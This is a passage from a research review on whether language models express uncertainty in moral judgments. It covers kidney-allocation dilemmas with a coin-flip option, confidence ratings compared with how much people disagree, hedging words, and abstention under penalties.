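4. They tell the model to judge the dilemma by those values.

One draw for the brother's dilemma might give most weight to autonomy and parental responsibility, and the next to family and loyalty. The model might then accept his refusal after the first draw and condemn it after the second. The draws depend on the topic and contain no information about how people voted on the dilemma.

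The average gap fell from 22 percentage points with the panel of models to 8, and from 31 to 5 on dilemmas with low consensus. Indiscriminate variation, like that of the coin-tossing model, would have widened the gap on dilemmas where people agree. The low overall average shows that this did not happen on any large scale. Replacing the 60 values with the six broader themes of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement.

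Some of these figures are probably too favorable. The result depends on a setting, α, that controls how far the frequencies for a topic may depart from the overall ones. The researchers tried five values of α, for which the average gap ranged from 8 to 18.2 points, and reported the best result. The 5-point gap is also surprisingly small. Even if a model had exactly the right probability of each verdict, 32 independent answers would miss an almost even human split by about 7 points on average, by chance. The most useful figure comes from 300 new dilemmas, on which the gap fell from 24 points to 11.

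Prompting by demographic group has had mixed results. When Russo and colleagues told models to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders, the average gap was 0.29, no better than the OpenAI models without such instructions. Profiles based on commenters' posting histories reduced it to 0.27. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which studies survey questions in different countries, reports more success from combining answers across demographic groups and across several perspectives within each group. The improvement came mainly on questions where no answer had more than 60% support. The method may have done better because it averages many estimates of how opinions are distributed, whereas Russo and colleagues collected one verdict per persona.

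Neither method makes a model doubt its judgment. With sampled values, the variation comes from the random draw, and the model may be as certain as before about what each set of values implies. Sampling values is better suited to simulating a population than to measuring a model's uncertainty.

### Should one model answer like a crowd?

The natural comparison for repeated answers from one model is repeated answers from one person. When 50 people choose A and 50 choose B, each may hold a firm opinion, so we wouldn't expect any one of them to choose A half the time. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave their usual answer about 86% of the time on a pair of patients that split the group 53 to 47. The models in STAR were only a little steadier, at just over 91% on evenly split scenarios. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the models look more like one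 person with settled opinions than like a failed attempt to reproduce the range of answers in a group.

Taubenfeld and colleagues accept part of this objection. They don't think an assistant should draw its advice at random from the population's opinions, and they point out that users value consistency. But they worry that a single model advises millions of people. Suppose a million people ask about a dilemma that divides the public evenly. If each asked a random acquaintance, about half a million would hear each recommendation. If they all asked a model with 91% agreement, about 910,000 would hear the same one. Spreading them across ten models with 83% agreement would reduce that only to 830,000.

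A person with firm opinions advises a few friends, who also hear from others, so that person's advice does little to make everyone's opinions alike. But the million users above could end up following the same advice on a question where they have no good reason to agree. They would also miss a reason for doubt, because they wouldn't see how divided people are. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people weakened their judgments three times as often after seeing how divided others were.

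Random advice would still be a poor solution, because a user who asked twice might get opposite verdicts, and when 95% of people agree, one user in 20 would receive advice that nearly everyone rejects. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways for a model to respond to disagreement. It can reproduce how often people give each answer, answer from a perspective that the user specifies, or present the range of views. Only the first requires its verdicts to vary between runs. A model that told every user that people are divided over the brother's refusal and explained why would be both consistent and informative. A test that accepts only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would miss such an answer. It would also miss the model's knowledge of how opinion divides, which asking for proportions reveals better than repeated sampling does.

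Russo and colleagues tested such replies by combining several sampled value profiles into one explanation. A hundred participants each compared five of these explanations with ordinary ones. They rated the combined explanations 4.46 on a seven-point scale for reflecting more than one reasonable perspective, compared with 4.11 for the ordinary ones, and found the two kinds about equally clear and useful. They preferred the combined version in 51.6% of comparisons. Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant, but a lead of that size could easily arise by chance in 500 comparisons.

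## Do models decline to choose when they are allowed to?

When language models are asked which of two patients should get a kidney, they seldom decline to choose, even when they are allowed to answer with a coin flip. Some newer models do prefer a lottery when the patients differ only in past behavior, but their other answers suggest that they favor it because it is fair, not because they are in doubt. In free text, models often hedge before answering a moral question, but it is unclear whether they hedge more on harder questions.

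### Fourteen pairs of patients, sixty times over

Dickerson and colleagues gave language models 14 of the pairs of patients that McElfresh and colleagues had shown to people. The patients in each pair differ in age, drinks per day or number of dependent children. In nine pairs they differ in only one of these, and in the other five they differ in at least two. In one of those five, the choice is between a 55-year-old who has two children and consumes two drinks a day and an 18-year-old who has no children and doesn't drink.

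The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Each received the 14 pairs 60 times at a temperature of 1, with its earlier answers still in its context.

At first, the models had to pick a patient. People gave the less popular answer 17.3% of the time, while the reported figures for models ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). These figures compare each model with its own usual answer, so a model can score close to zero while consistently disagreeing with people. For example, when the only difference between two patients was that one had one child and the other had two, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one child in 92% of runs, although people tended to favor patients with more dependents.

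A second experiment suggests why the models wavered so little. Dickerson and colleagues described eight patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer, and compared every pair. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking, but could still prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Regardless of the other features, both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker. Under such a rule, few choices are close, because the other features matter only when the patients match on the one the model puts first.

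### A coin that models rarely flip

Dickerson and colleagues then added "Flip a coin" to the permitted answers. In the original study, people chose the coin about 30% of the time. The models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did.

The result held under most changes to the experiment. The researchers replaced the coin flip with four other answers: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The last lets a model express doubt about the facts, and the others give moral reasons for not choosing. Models rarely picked any of them, although the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin flip, but they also produced a lot of gibberish, so this is poor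 evidence of doubt.

Hiding a model's earlier answers had a small effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro then flipped the coin every time on two pairs of patients who differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so on one pair. People also often flip a coin when patients differ by a single drink. However, a model that flips the coin in every run is giving a fixed answer rather than wavering between the patients.

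In the original counts, indecision ranges from 7 of 62 people on one pair to 35 of 62 on another. Dickerson and colleagues understate this variation when they describe human indecision as mostly uniform across the scenarios. A model that flipped a coin 30% of the time on every pair would show the right amount of indecision overall, but too much on some pairs and too little on others.

### Teaching models to hesitate

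To see whether models could learn this behavior, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on decisions from McElfresh and colleagues' second experiment, in which one group of 132 people could flip a coin and another 132 could not. For each version of the experiment, the models trained on the first 30 of each person's 40 decisions (3,960 in total) and then predicted the last ten.

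The researchers also trained two much simpler programs on the same decisions: a small neural network and a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. The table gives the percentage of decisions each predicted correctly.

| Model | No coin, before | No coin, after | Coin allowed, before | Coin allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
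| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

None of the four language models flipped a coin before fine-tuning, and all of them did so fairly often afterwards. But in over 60% of the decisions where the models flipped a coin, the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to flip a coin in over 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped one. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models more indecisive without teaching them when indecision is appropriate.

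A model can doubt as often as a person does, but about different decisions. For example, a person and a model might each flip a coin on 25 of 100 decisions, with no overlap between the two sets. If the model picked its 25 at random, about six would be the same as the person's.

The untrained models never flipped a coin, so they were wrong whenever a person did. Their accuracy was about a fifth to a quarter lower in the version with the coin, so people probably flipped on roughly that share of decisions, or somewhat more if the remaining decisions were easier to predict. Coin flips made at random would then have matched a person's about 20 to 25% of the time. The trained models' flips matched less than 40% of the time, so these models may have learned something about when people flip, but not much.

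### Could anyone predict the coin flips?

This test may be unfair to the models. Each example describes two patients and gives one person's decision, but contains nothing else about that person. If half of people would flip a coin on a certain pair, a model has no basis for predicting whether this person would.

McElfresh and colleagues' first experiment shows how much this matters, because 62 people answered the same 15 pairs. Imagine a perfect imitator that knows what share of people, f, flipped a coin on each pair, and flips with exactly that probability. The share of its coin flips that match those of a randomly chosen person is:

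Σ f² / Σ f ≈ 0.35, summed over the 15 pairs

Even with perfect knowledge of the group, this imitator would misplace about 65% of its coin flips on those 15 pairs and miss about 65% of people's. The fine-tuned models did about as well on the first measure, misplacing over 60% of their coin flips, but worse on the second, missing over 75% of people's. This comparison is only approximate because the fine-tuning experiment used different pairs.

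Accuracy is also a poor measure of doubt, because it rewards a model for always giving the most common answer. The coin flip was the single most common human answer on only one of the 15 pairs. A model that maximized accuracy would flip a coin only on that pair and would miss 240 of the 275 human coin flips.

The simple programs in the table support this explanation. They used only the patients' ages, drinks and dependents, and predicted 64 to 67% of decisions correctly when a coin was available. Qwen 3 14B did about as well, at 65.8%, so it may have learned most of what those three features can reveal about a stranger's decision.

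Dickerson and colleagues also fitted separate programs to 20 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other 20. With the coin available, accuracy rose to 71.1% for the decision tree and 76.1% for the neural network. Some coin flips that look random across a group may therefore follow a pattern within one person. But these figures cover all three answers, so they don't show how well the programs predicted coin flips. Part of the improvement could come from identifying the 26 people who never flipped.

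McElfresh and colleagues' results suggest that individual decisions are only modestly predictable. The rule that best predicted new decisions was that a person flips a coin when both patients seem deserving. It typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 44%, compared with 33% for guessing at random among three answers.

Language models made little use of information about a person's other decisions. When Dickerson and colleagues put 20 of a person's decisions in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in predicting the rest rose from 47.2% to 54.3%, but GPT-4o's fell from 47.5% to 44.5%. Both were much less accurate than simple programs fitted to the same 20 decisions.

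A fairer target would be the share of people who flip a coin on each pair. Dickerson and colleagues similarly suggest that models may need training to match the whole distribution of human choices.

### Newer models that prefer a lottery

Three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), later found models that chose randomly most of the time. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, they tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

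In a dilemma about which of two patients should receive a kidney, the patients are identical except that one used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. The options are to choose either patient or to decide randomly. In an earlier study with the same dilemma, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials.

The models' other answers suggest that this reflects a firm moral position rather than indecision. On a seven-point scale, models gave an average rating of 5.6 to the statement that it would be unfair to decide based on the patient's behavior, while people gave it 3.9. In their written reasoning, the models usually acknowledged that the patient was responsible but set this aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. That reasoning may not reveal what produced their answers, but it is consistent with the ratings.

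Hosseini and colleagues also repeated the question with different labels for the third option, using five of the models:

| Third option | How often models chose it |
|---|---|
| "Decide randomly" | 79.3% |
| "Leave it to chance" | 77.8% |
| "Flip a coin" | 73.5% |
| "Decline to choose" | 59.1% |

A model that was simply unsure should pick "decline to choose" at least as often as "flip a coin". The lower figure for "decline to choose" suggests that models picked the coin flip partly because it gave both patients an equal chance. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not show this difference, and chose the third option in every trial under all four labels.

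Hosseini and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because they used different patients. Age, dependents and general health are widely accepted reasons for preferring one patient, so models use them. Most of the models reject past behavior as a reason. In the earlier study, models usually favored the lighter drinker when two patients differed only in drinking, but they could have treated drinking as a sign of poorer health. The later study ruled this out by making the medical effects of the behavior equal.

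This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, so differences in training between older and newer models could also account for some of the change. Running the newer models on the original 14 pairs would help separate the two explanations.

### Dilemmas where "ambiguous" is correct

Researchers can avoid the problem of unpredictable individuals by writing dilemmas in which doubt is the right answer. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas and descriptions of characters with different values. A model must judge whether a character would find an action acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". The correct answer is "ambiguous" if the character cares equally about the values on both sides, and "yes" or "no" if the character sees both sides but puts one first. Three annotators who didn't know the intended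 answers agreed almost perfectly with one another.

| Model | Correct when values are balanced | Correct when one value comes first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.0% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12.5% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 123B | 62.9% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 answered "ambiguous" too rarely, but mostly in the right cases. It gave that answer in 24.1% of the balanced cases and in at most 4.6% of the cases with a clear priority, since 4.6% was its total error rate there. If the two kinds of case were equally common, at least 84% of its "ambiguous" answers would be correct. The fine-tuned kidney models had the opposite problem, though their target was much less predictable.

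Some models also expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their answers. In one dilemma, a character must either debit a customer's account without consent or let someone lose her job. Qwen3-32B's reasoning wavered between "maybe the answer is no" and suggesting that the character might see the debit as a necessary evil, but its answer was a plain "no". Lee and colleagues found similar mismatches in DeepSeek 3.1, but Claude Sonnet 4's answers usually matched the tone of its reasoning.

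The test measures whether a model recognizes a character's mixed feelings, but a model could do this well without being unsure what the character ought to do.

### Hedging and refusing in free text

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice rarely give it a list of permitted answers. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) examined what models write in free text about well-known dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford for his dying wife. The models often began by writing that such dilemmas have no universally accepted solution, that context could change the judgment, or that they had no personal preferences. They usually chose an option anyway.

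These qualifications are hard to interpret. "Reasonable people disagree" is about other people and "I have no personal preferences" is about the model, so neither expresses doubt about whether Heinz should steal the drug. The models also apologized for their limitations and praised the question, which suggests that some of the caution is habit.

Refusals are also hard to interpret, because a high refusal rate may show only that a model had trouble with the instructions. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), some models failed to give a valid decision on moral dilemmas, but the researchers had the impression that many of these apparent refusals were formatting mistakes. Many models gave a valid answer to every dilemma within one or two attempts, and small changes to the prompt could considerably change the response rate.

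A model can also reject both options because it prefers a third. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* added a compromise and a reframed solution to two-option dilemmas. Models agreed with people's decisions to leave the original options much more than with their decisions to keep to them. Most of the agreement about leaving came from the compromise. In free text, a compromise can look like indecision, although it may be a definite recommendation.

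To find out whether a model hedges because a question is hard or because of its topic, a researcher would have to vary difficulty and topic separately. On assisted dying, a hard question is whether to help a dying mother who asks to die, and an easy one is whether a nurse may kill a patient who wishes to live. On a holiday roster, a hard question is which of two colleagues with equally strong claims should get the same week off, and an easy one is whether to forge a colleague's signature. A model that hedges on both questions about dying and neither about the roster is responding to the topic, while one that hedges only on the two hard questions is responding to difficulty. Researchers can't use famous dilemmas to tell these patterns apart, because those dilemmas are hard, sensitive and familiar from training.

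## Does the confidence that models state track anything?

The confidence a language model states in a moral judgment roughly indicates how much people disagree about the case, but it poorly predicts how far the model's judgment lies from the average person's. Researchers learn more about disagreement by asking models directly how people's answers would divide.

### Confidence in 144 moral judgments

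*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' confidence with the judgments of 727 Americans, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The researchers took 72 scenarios from an earlier study and wrote another 72 by changing morally relevant details, such as how much harm someone causes and whether they intend it.

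Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, answered five questions about each scenario, in this order:

1. How moral is it, from −4 to 4?
2. How confusing would people find the wording, from 1 to 7?
3. How much would people's ratings vary, from 1 to 7?
4. What would be the standard deviation of people's ratings? (This is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average.)
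5. How confident is the model in its answer to question 1, from 1 to 7?

Dillion and colleagues cite three earlier studies, all from 2025, in which models stated their confidence on moral tasks. The studies, by Coleman and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Wu and Deng, together covered classic dilemmas, judgments of what is acceptable, and decisions that depend on values. They generally used confidence to compare models or conditions, or to see how stable a model's values were, and did not test whether a confident model was more likely to agree with people.

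The table shows how closely the models' answers tracked people's. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. "Disagreement" is the actual standard deviation of people's ratings, and "distance" is the gap between the model's own rating and the human average.

| Correlation between | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and disagreement | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.44 |
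| Predicted variation and disagreement | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Predicted standard deviation and disagreement | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Confidence and distance | −0.21 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

All three models were less confident about scenarios that divided people more. The link was strongest in GPT-5, the newest, but even there it was loose. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.44 means that GPT-5 would be less confident about the more divisive of two random scenarios about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its estimates of the standard deviation would identify the more divisive scenario about 68% of the time.

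The order of the questions may have helped, because GPT-5 estimated people's disagreement twice in the same reply before stating its confidence. A user who only asks "How sure are you?" might get a less informative number.

The rating scale may also have contributed to this result, because ratings can't vary much when their average is near the end of the scale. If the average is −3.9, the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.9, whereas at an average of 0 it could be as high as 4. A model that stated more confidence about atrocities than about white lies would therefore seem to track disagreement, even if its confidence was unrelated to which white lies divide people. Comparing scenarios with the same average rating would be a harder test.

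Low confidence can also reflect unclear wording rather than moral doubt. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were less confident about scenarios that people found confusing. Models can predict this confusion fairly well. Over a larger set of 204 scenarios, which included odd ones such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of their own confusion.

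Confidence did not consistently predict how far a model's ratings were from the human average (last row of the table). Higher confidence went with slightly smaller distances for GPT-3.5 Turbo, slightly larger ones for GPT-4o-mini, and neither for GPT-5. GPT-5 ranked the scenarios almost exactly as people did (correlation 0.97), but its ratings still had errors that confidence could have predicted. They were typically about one point from the human average, while the averages of two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23. A weak link could have been missed, because 144 scenarios are too few to detect a correlation of −0.15 reliably.

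Dillion and colleagues describe the models' estimates of their own error as poorly calibrated, but they measured something closer to discrimination, because a score of 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

### Wrong, or only in the minority?

A rating far from the human average is not always an error, since a model may state high confidence that most people judge a case too harshly. Question 5 asked models how confident they were in their own ratings, so it is unclear why that confidence should predict agreement with anyone else.

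A second part of the study avoids this problem by asking for predictions, which can be checked against survey results. Dillion and colleagues took questions about moral values from a 32-country survey on family and gender roles. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B estimated the average answer to each question and rated their confidence in that estimate from 1 to 7. The survey data came out after both models' training ended, although the models may have learned from earlier rounds.

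The main analysis used the 36 questions with a fixed set of answers. Across individual questions in individual countries, GPT-4.1's confidence had almost no correlation with its error (−0.04), while Llama was somewhat more accurate when it was more confident (−0.22). When the models estimated averages for all the countries combined, the correlation was −0.39 for Llama but 0.35 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 tended to be more confident on questions where its error was larger.

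GPT-4.1's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy by country. Its estimates had smaller errors in countries where its average confidence was higher (a correlation of −0.42). Llama's correlation of −0.29 could be due to chance, since there are only 32 countries. GPT-4.1's confidence could therefore help a user decide whether to trust its estimates for Japan or the United States, but not identify which moral questions it had misjudged.

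Llama's confidence was also only weakly related to its accuracy when it predicted individuals' answers. It received the age, sex, religion and other details of 16,000 survey participants, tried to answer as each of them would, and then rated its accuracy. Its answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with the participants' real answers, and its confidence had a correlation of −0.14 with the size of its error.

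### Asking for the split instead of a vote

Repeated sampling treats a model's answers as if they came from different people. Dillion and colleagues compared this with asking the model directly about a group of people. They obtained the predicted spread of ratings for each moral scenario in several ways:

- **Repeated sampling:** the model gives its own rating 500 times at a temperature of 1.
- **Proportions:** the model estimates the share of people who would choose each of the nine ratings.
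- **Mean and standard deviation:** the model estimates both figures, and the researchers turn them into a bell curve that stops at the ends of the scale.
- **Hybrid:** the researchers average the results of the previous two methods.

The table gives the distributional gap, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match people's. The measure is extended here to nine ratings.

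| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Proportions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Asking GPT-5 for proportions halved the mismatch. Weaker models had more trouble giving nine separate percentages, and Qwen3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Asking these models for a single estimate of the spread worked better.

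The comparison is a little unfair to repeated sampling, because the model was giving its own opinion and had no reason to vary it. In the family survey it did have a reason, because it was told to answer as one randomly selected participant. The mismatch for all countries combined was still 0.52 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Llama. Asking for proportions instead reduced it to 0.13 and 0.24. Giving Llama the details of individual participants reduced its mismatch less, to 0.37.

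One possible reason is that a model gives its best guess each time. If it estimates that 60% of people agree with a statement, "agree" is the best guess for any one randomly chosen person. A model that gives the best guess 500 times will answer "agree" 500 times, even though it could have reported the 60% accurately.

A model can achieve a better match without knowing which scenarios divide people. The standard deviation of people's ratings averaged about 1.3 to 1.4 in both halves of the scenario set, so a model that judged the average rating well and always guessed a spread of 1.35 would beat one that repeated a single rating. The correlations of 0.32 to 0.53 between predicted and actual standard deviations are the evidence that models know something about particular scenarios. Dillion and colleagues call these correlations moderate and note that the estimates were often inaccurate.

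Still, the results show that a model may be able to estimate how much people disagree even when its verdicts don't reflect that disagreement, and its confidence reflects it only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's direct estimates of variation tracked disagreement about twice as closely as its confidence did, while GPT-5's confidence tracked it almost as closely as its direct estimates. Asking a model how people would answer a moral question is therefore a better way to find out whether the question is divisive than judging by how sure the model sounds.

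### Confident on hard questions, cautious on easy ones

Researchers have studied stated confidence much more thoroughly on questions with known answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems from a law school entrance exam. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right.

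That average combines errors in both directions. Nearly all the models were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them, and overconfident on the logic problems, where they got only 58.6% right. People show the same "hard-easy effect". A likely explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. As questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does.

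Michael and colleagues invented a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that its guess is within a certain number of years. US life tables give the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

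The true chance rose by 82.4 points, while stated confidence rose by 46.3, or 56% as much. This gap came mainly from the weaker "chat" models. The correlation between stated and true chances averaged 0.94 among the five models marketed for reasoning and 0.48 among the other six.

If confidence in moral verdicts adjusted equally slowly, models would be most overconfident on the most divisive dilemmas. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% when 95% of people agree with it. If that confidence fell by only 56% as much as agreement did, it would still be about 70% on an evenly split dilemma. This is a guess based on a different task, but researchers could test it by asking models how confident they are that others would agree with them on dilemmas with known vote shares.

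### Are people any better?

Michael and colleagues had no human participants of their own. Cash and colleagues, whose football study is described in the first section, also compared chatbots with people on the Oscars, a drawing game, general trivia, and facts about life at an unnamed university. The chatbots were the most advanced free versions available at the time, from late 2023 to early 2025.

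Across the five studies, chatbots estimated how many answers they had got right more accurately than people did in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as accurately in four and less accurately in seven. They were better than people at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, in ten of 28 comparisons, about the same in 14 and worse in four. Both groups were often poor at this. On the trivia questions, people's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.65.

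The drawing game exposed a difference. Participants looked at 20 sketches and guessed what each one showed.

| | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became more accurate after they had played. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, yet became more confident afterwards. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of struggling for an answer, which chatbots presumably lack. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates also became more accurate after both tasks it attempted.

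This comparison only partly carries over to moral questions, because nobody can count correct moral verdicts. But people might still learn something from how much they struggle with a moral question. People in the kidney experiments took longer when their answers were less stable, and someone who notices their own hesitation could lower their confidence. Even without an answer key, researchers could ask both people and models to judge a set of dilemmas and estimate how many verdicts they would repeat on a second asking, then present the dilemmas again the next day.

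### Saying "might" and scoring five out of five

The confidence a model expresses can depend on whether it has to use words or numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The only justified answer is that it might be. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, the answer is a definite yes.

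The model expressed certainty when it should have, but it was also wrongly certain on some of the 300 puzzles without a definite answer. This happened on 14% of them when it completed a sentence in its own words, and on 27% when it could answer "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave the top score on 80% of these puzzles.

To see why, the researchers identified 20 features in the model's internal activity that pushed it toward uncertain wording. When they strengthened these features, the model corrected 32 of the 34 sentences in which it had been wrongly certain. A similar change turned 30 of 82 mistaken answers into "I don't know", but lowered only one of 241 mistaken top confidence scores. The signal that governed the model's wording therefore had little effect on the scores it gave.

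The numerical question may have confused the model. Mazzaccara and colleagues asked how confident it was "about the answer to the yes/no question", and a model could be completely confident that the puzzle can't be solved. The same ambiguity arises in ethics, where someone may be certain that a dilemma has no right answer. They also tested only one small model, without letting it reason first. Reasoning models' strong results on LifeEval suggest that numerical confidence can be more reliable than it was in this test.

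The error rates depend on an answer key because logic determines whether a puzzle has a definite answer. Formats can be compared without a key, so a researcher could present the same moral dilemma in all three and check whether a model that writes "you should probably refuse" also abstains when it can and gives a score below the maximum. If it doesn't, the 1-to-7 scores in the study by Dillion and colleagues may miss doubt that the model would express in a sentence.

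### What does "perhaps" mean to a model?

A model's hedging words could be informative even if they don't match people's usage, as long as the model used them consistently. If it consistently wrote "perhaps" where most people would write "probably", a user could learn to adjust. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

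They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the same question again K times and having another model check which of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

internal confidence = 1 − (number of contradictions) / K

Suppose a model writes, "I think the treaty was signed in 1648." If 5 of 20 new answers contradict this, its internal confidence in the sentence is 0.75, whether or not the date is correct. The average over every sentence in which the model writes "I think" is the internal confidence that goes with that phrase.

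Within one set of questions, the model's average confidence in sentences with a given phrase was a reasonable guide to its confidence in new sentences with that phrase, with typical errors between 0.08 and 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one set to another, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so the same phrase meant different levels of confidence in different subjects. Different phrases also had similar averages within a subject, which made them hard to tell apart.

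Most models kept the phrases in roughly the same order of confidence from one subject to another, but largely because they were more confident in sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from its choice of "perhaps" over "I think".

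This method would work on moral questions without change, but the results could look odd because models tend to give the same moral verdict each time, even when people are evenly split. If a model gave such a verdict with a "perhaps", Liu and Cohan's measure would count the hedge as understating the model's confidence. But the "perhaps" might reflect disagreement among people, which repeated sampling can't detect.

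### Answering despite the penalty

If a model means what it states, its confidence should affect what it does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by letting models either answer a factual question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points, where the prompt states the value of λ. If a model's confidence is c, its expected score for answering is:

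c − (1 − c)λ

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, c, is greater than λ / (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 10, it needs about 91%, and with a penalty of 100, about 99%. At 80% confidence and a penalty of 10, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the model should abstain.

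As the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence and willingness to answer changed little. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. On HLE, a set of very difficult questions, penalties of 10 or more should have led the models to abstain often. GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% there, but its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

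Wang and colleagues then made the decisions for the models, using the rule above and each model's stated confidence. This raised every model's score on HLE, but the scores were all still negative, and a model that abstained from every question would have beaten them with a score of 0. Wang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the confidence was often useful, but scores this low don't establish that. Stated confidence was badly calibrated on HLE, with expected calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85.

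The finding that models ignore their stated confidence is more secure, because it holds whether or not that confidence is accurate. It seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single estimated belief predicts much of what a capable model does. But their models mostly made decisions such as whether a patient needed a test, while Wang and colleagues' models had to decide whether to answer at all. Models may be able to act on probabilities but have a strong tendency to answer, which would also fit their tendency not to flip a coin between two kidney patients.

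Researchers could run the same check on moral dilemmas. They might give a model 1 point if its verdict matches most people's, subtract 10 if it doesn't, and give 0 for abstaining. A model that puts the chance of a match at 80% should then abstain.

Without a standard such as the majority view, researchers could not award points, but they could still see whether a model becomes more willing to abstain as the stakes rise. They would have to consider the consequences of abstaining. The factual test has no penalty for it, but a hospital that declines to choose between two patients may lose both, and a son who gets no advice about his dying mother still has to decide what to do.

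## Do confident verdicts survive a change of wording?

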